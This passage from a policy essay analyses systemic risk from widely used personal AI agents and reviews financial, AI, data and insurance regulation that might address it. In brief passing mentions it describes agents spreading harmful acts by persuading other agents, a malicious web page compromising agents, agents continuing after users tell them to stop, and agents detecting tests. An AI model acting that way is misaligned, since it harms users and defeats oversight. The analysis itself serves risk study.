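In Nagaraj and Lee's example, θ is 1, φ is 0.5, φ₀ is 0.01, p is 3% and τ is 0.95. If every agent is exposed and there is no prevention, the result is 0.304. Either halving the exposed share or setting prevention to 0.5 lowers it to 0.157. If an update has reached only a tenth of agents, the result is 0.039. Adding agents or improving detection after the act does not change the result.

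Detection is useless in Nagaraj and Lee's model because they assume that it comes too late to change what the agents do. That assumption is reasonable for a single message but too strict for a fault that lasts all day, since a provider that notices the first wrong transfers can stop the later ones. They acknowledge that this part of their framework is static, so the theorem doesn't account for time. The theorem also assumes that every irreversible act does the same harm and that, once the shock has happened, each agent acts or doesn't act independently of the others.

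The remaining options are to remove the dangerous ability or expose fewer agents. OpenAI removes abilities by making dots' background work read-only and leaving password changes to the principal. But an agent that can't send anything can't do many of the jobs people want it for.

Nagaraj and Lee qualify their own result for agents that can contact one another. One agent's message can make another believe that a harmful act has its principal's approval, so the exposed share grows from g to a larger share, x:

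x = 1 − (1−g) · e^(−βx)

If 1% of agents are exposed at first, the share rises to about 2% when β is 0.5 and to 59% when β is 1.5. At the higher β, starting with 10% exposed would give 67%, so cutting the initial exposure by nine-tenths would achieve little. Limiting which agents can contact one another is therefore a third way to reduce the harm.

Requiring a person's approval before an act counts as prevention, because the agent can't complete the act alone. If people catch 60% of the extra harmful acts, c₃ is 0.6 and the figure in the example falls from 0.304 to 0.128. But a shared fault can produce more requests than people have time to check. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, which used made-up inputs, reviewers caught 90% of the harmful actions they examined but couldn't examine everything. About 660 irreversible disasters per million sessions still got through.

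A delay gives people time to catch a mistake before it becomes permanent. Gmail lets users cancel an email for up to 30 seconds after pressing "send". An agent provider could hold large transfers and insurance cancellations for 24 hours, and stop all those still waiting if it found a fault. That would have been long enough to catch Grok's July 2025 fault, but not the Claude bugs of that summer. Users would need to personally approve any acts that can't wait a day.

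The table compares all eight measures.

| Measure | Outages | Faulty updates | Security flaws | Choosing alike | Provider's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Helps if it has room and fails separately | Helps if someone notices the fault | Adds a target | Helps a little | Helps |
| Model on the device | Covers simple tasks | Covers simple tasks | Adds a shared model that is slower to fix | Little effect | Helps a little |
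| Portable memory and permissions | Makes a backup more useful | Makes leaving easier | Can carry altered memories | Little effect | Helps |
| Separate groups | Helps | Helps only if versions differ | Limits spread | Little effect | No effect |
| Staggered updates | Helps when an update is the cause | Helps | Harmful if fixes are slow | Helps a little | No effect |
| Random timing | Helps recovery | Little effect | Little effect | Prevents rushes | No effect |
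| Limits on money | No effect | Reduces losses | Reduces losses | Slows a bank run | Adds a way to block people |
| Approval or delay | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Does little about steering |

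## Regulation of a provider that many people depend on

Most of these measures cost the provider money, while much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. Suppose a day-long failure costs a provider $20 million in refunds and lost customers, its ten million users $10 each, and airlines, banks and pharmacies another $50 million. A backup system that cuts the yearly chance of such a day from 10% to 5% is worth $8.5 million a year to everyone together, but only $1 million to the provider. If the system costs $4 million a year, the provider has no financial reason to buy it.

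Users won't make up for a provider's lack of resilience by buying their own backups. Someone with a 10% chance of losing $10 shouldn't pay $20 a year for a second agent, even though each person with a working backup means one fewer caller on the airline's phone line. Users also can't see how much a provider spends on resilience, so spending more wins it few customers. Lawsuits could make the provider pay for more of the harm, but in 2025 OpenAI's standard American terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months.

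Underspending on prevention is worse for attacks that spread. Nagaraj and Lee show that in a population linked by contagion, the shortfall is proportional to how far a failure spreads. At a branching ratio of 0.9, one compromised agent leads to about ten in total, so its owner bears only about a tenth of the harm. They treat this shortfall as the main economic argument for regulation. It resembles the conflict between what is safest for each person and what is safest for everyone.

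### How finance supervises shared suppliers

Banks faced the problem of depending on a shared technology supplier before personal AI agents existed. A bank can check its own contract with a cloud company, but it can't see or fix the risk that comes from thousands of other banks using the same company.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to test their systems, report serious technology failures and plan how they would leave a supplier. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in the first annual report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

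DORA also lets the EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and markets designate "critical" suppliers and oversee them directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the supervisors collect the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assess how much the financial system relies on each supplier, whether it supports critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. A supplier can object before the final decision.

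On 18 November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 companies as critical providers under DORA. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes them as cloud companies, data-centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists. Cloudflare, whose oversized file caused a worldwide outage that same day, was not among them. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that some suppliers missing from the list could meet the criteria for designation, and suggests that supervisors might reach them by examining the designated companies' subcontractors.

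A designated company from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months, or financial firms can't keep using it. Its overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. According to Legiscope, the company may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using it.

The fines are small relative to a company's revenue. Article 35 of DORA (European Union, 2022) caps the penalty at 1% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day that it fails to comply with an overseer's demands, for up to six months. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $1 million a day, or about $180 million in total, which is half a percent of its annual revenue. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some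 risk managers also doubt how much control supervisors will have over American cloud companies, even with European subsidiaries on DORA's list.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury can designate a supplier only if a failure in its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). Designated suppliers must manage the risks to those services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They must also test their plans against severe but plausible disruptions.

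The Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

### No AI developer on either list

Neither the EU nor Britain has designated OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Google and Microsoft run AI models, but British oversight covers only specific services they sell to the financial sector.

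At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). AI companies have shown interest in being designated, and DORA lets suppliers request it. In 2025 the European Union published rules on the evidence that such a request must contain.

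In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the British government designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first list includes the cloud companies, but the government will probably not designate the AI developers by the deadline. Under the process described in Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, a supplier has three months to make its case and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide. A process that began in December 2026 could therefore last until June 2027.

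Financial firms are becoming more dependent on AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the most important AI systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). According to European Central Bank research, shared AI suppliers can expose firms to the same risks even when the firms use AI for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

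Even if both regimes covered every major AI developer, they would miss much of the risk from personal agents, because they apply only to services sold to financial firms. In the bank-run example, 400,000 agents withdraw $4 billion on behalf of the bank's customers, and the bank itself may buy nothing from the agents' provider. Supervising the models that OpenAI sells to banks could still help dots indirectly, since those models and dots may run in the same data centres. But the supervisors would have no clear power over how a dot handles someone's savings.

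The regimes also leave financial firms responsible for their own suppliers, which is harder when the supplier's product is an AI agent. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation assumes a firm understands and controls the technology it uses. A bank may know how its staff use a model but not how the model fails, while the reverse may be true of the developer. Reed and colleagues want regulators to supervise companies further up the supply chain as well. Microsoft funded the research, but that is little reason for suspicion because the proposal would add to Microsoft's duties.

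### What counts as an incident in AI law

Unlike the financial regimes, AI laws cover the companies that run personal agents. But they deal mainly with what a powerful model can do, and much less with how many people depend on it.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has this risk. Developers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, this maximum is about six times that under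 DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for the financial sector.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits personal agents poorly. It covers risks "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Hacker and colleagues argue that this overlooks ordinary models that many people use. If ten million agents ran on a modest model, its failure could do great harm. The definition also mentions a model's reach, and the Commission can consider the number of registered users when it designates a model, so a broader reading is possible. Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act handles this better because it bases its strictest duties on size. Those duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, though a personal agent isn't obviously either.

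Under the AI Act, developers have to report an incident only if it is "serious", meaning that it leads to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A six-hour outage wouldn't normally qualify. An update that made agents empty people's savings accounts might count as serious harm to property. Steering users would qualify if it broke discrimination law, for instance by sending people of one ethnicity to more expensive lenders, but probably not if it cost each user $2 a year. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

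California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a narrower set of incidents, which it calls "critical safety incidents", within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property losses. The model must also have done one of a few specific things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Other reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone.

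If an update made ten million agents each send $150 to the wrong account, the loss would be $1.5 billion, but theft normally requires intent, so a mistake probably wouldn't count. It might count if the agents carried on after their users told them to stop, because they would arguably have evaded those users' control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor could examine a provider's rollout procedures only if those procedures are part of the safety plans the law covers.

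| Law | Long outage | Faulty update | Mass steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if it causes a listed harm, such as a death | If it causes a listed harm | Mainly if it breaches fundamental rights |
| California SB 53 | No | Only in extreme cases | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Only in extreme cases | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | Probably only in extreme cases | Probably not |

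Cybersecurity law comes closer to covering outages. Under rules the EU adopted in 2024, a cloud company must report an incident if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report an incident that limits the service for more than an hour for over a million EU users or over 5% of its EU users, whichever is fewer. These rules cover software offered over the internet, so they may well apply to personal agents. But a provider would usually not have to report a faulty update that left every agent running.

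Britain has no general AI law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop AI systems, and liability among the gaps.

### The right to leave

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers. A company can require at most two months' notice and normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, it can't charge for switching. The Act covers many kinds of online software, probably including personal agents, though it fits business cloud services better.

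A customer can take the data that their use of the service generated, but not the provider's trade secrets. A stored note that someone never accepts store credit should therefore move with them. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, also gives people a right to move their data, but regulators interpret it as covering what people supplied and records of what they did, not conclusions that a company drew about them. If the agent inferred the preference, the GDPR might not cover it.

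The Digital Markets Act goes further, but only for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. They must give users continuous, free access to their data, and they can't favor their own products over rivals' in rankings. That ban doesn't cover a seller who pays for a better position. The Commission has designated WhatsApp, where some people use Muse, but this doesn't automatically extend the duties to Muse. According to Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, the Commission was also planning in October to designate AWS and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

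Laws on switching providers and exporting data help someone who is unhappy with a provider more than someone whose provider is down. A move that takes 30 days doesn't help during a three-hour outage, and an exported file doesn't include working access to the person's email and bank.

### Why insurers avoid shared losses

Insurance could give a provider a reason to be careful, because a riskier provider would pay higher premiums. But losses that hit many customers at once are expensive to insure. Suppose an insurer sells a million policies, each covering a 1% yearly chance of a $100 loss. The average payout is $1 million a year, but if one provider's failure causes all the losses, the insurer has to keep $100 million available. If investors want an 8% return for risking that money, the insurer must pay them $8 million a year. It therefore has to charge about $9 per policy, before its own expenses,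 compared with about $1 if the losses were independent.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that insurers could manage a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

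Insurance policies that cover outages often pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours. OpenAI's outage on 23 July lasted less than seven hours, which means many businesses with this insurance would have received nothing.

Governments sometimes share losses that are too large for insurers, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. A similar scheme for AI would make insurance cheaper, but it could also make providers less careful unless they paid for the protection. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), who advise the European Systemic Risk Board, instead propose making AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk. Providers could bear their share by automatically compensating users after long outages, which would also spare people from having to dispute losses as small as $10.

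### Proposals that go further

A limit on market share would deal with concentration most directly. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the shared risk, so regulators need to limit dependence on any one model before something goes wrong. A 30% limit would require at least four providers. But Muse had more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network within three months of its launch, so a regulator might have to make Meta turn away customers who had only just chosen it. The four providers could also all depend on the same network company.

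American banking law sets a milder limit. A bank generally can't buy another if the combined company would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but it can pass 10% by attracting customers. The law makes an exception for failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan Chase to buy First Republic in 2023 even though it was already over the limit. A merger limit for agent providers would be easier to enforce than a cap on users, but it wouldn't stop a company from growing without mergers, as Muse did.

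Mandatory portability is less drastic. Since 2013, customers of most British banks have been able to move a current account in seven working days, with the banks redirecting their payments. An equivalent for agents would weaken a provider's threats even if few people used it, but it wouldn't reduce concentration if everyone moved to the same popular agent.

Regulators could also test how large groups of agents behave together. For instance, a regulator could simulate 10,000 households with different savings and histories, show all their agents the same report about a troubled bank, and count how many move money out of it. At 10 cents per agent, the test would cost $1,000, so the regulator could repeat it after every major model update.

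Central bank researchers already run related experiments on markets. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulations in which different kinds of AI produced very different market behaviour under similar conditions. Agents based on language models were less coordinated but more unpredictable. A regulator therefore can't assume that one system's result applies to another. Agents may also detect that they are being tested, and simulated households may not reproduce the crowd reactions that make a real bank run worse. The tests are still worth trying because they are inexpensive.

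Stress tests would put more pressure on the provider's own systems. A regulator might ask a provider to show that it could lose its largest data centre, or recover from an outage while traffic returned at three times the usual level. A bank that fails a stress test may have to hold more capital, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, because financial reserves can't reverse a message that has been sent. A provider that failed would instead need more spare computers, a slower rollout or narrower permissions for its agents.

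Some of the rules for utilities would suit agents. Water companies in England and Wales can't disconnect a home over an unpaid bill, because losing water does far more harm than the debt. Regulators could similarly require a provider to give notice, hear an appeal and leave people access to their records before closing an account, with exceptions for fraud. Regulating prices makes less sense while providers are still competing and models change every few months. Utility rules would also do little about steering, and a duty of loyalty would be more useful there.

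### The case against designation

Critics can fairly worry that supervision will protect the largest companies. If complying costs $10 million a year, a provider with ten million users pays $1 per user, but one with 100,000 users pays $100 per user. Both financial regimes avoid this by designating only suppliers that matter to the whole system. In *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), HM Treasury says it expects to designate only a small number.

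Designation might still help large companies by making them look safer. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers may prefer the one that regulators inspect, which could be part of why AI companies are interested in coming under DORA. British rules forbid a designated company from implying that regulators endorse it, but its customers may assume so anyway.

Supervision could also delay urgent repairs if regulators had to approve updates in advance. Neither DORA nor the British regime requires this, but stricter rules might later. In the Muse example, an attacker gained 2,500 machines a day through a malicious web page, so a two-week wait for approval of Meta's fix would give the attacker another 35,000. A sensible rule would let a provider release security fixes immediately and explain them afterwards, while requiring a staged rollout for new features.

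The most serious objection is that supervising a provider gives the government a way to reach everyone who uses it. Officials learn how the company works through regular inspections, and their power to punish it makes their informal requests harder to refuse. But the US government didn't need supervisory powers to issue its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, so leaving providers unregulated wouldn't remove the danger.

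A government's control over a provider depends on the powers in each law. DORA and the British regime concern the resilience of services to financial firms, so they give officials little excuse to demand changes to what a household's agent recommends. The Commission's power to withdraw a model under the AI Act is much broader, because one decision could stop every agent in the EU that runs on that model. Publishing the reasons for a withdrawal and allowing a quick appeal to a court would make this power harder to misuse. Except in an emergency, the Commission could also give the provider time to move people's agents to another model before the withdrawal takes effect.
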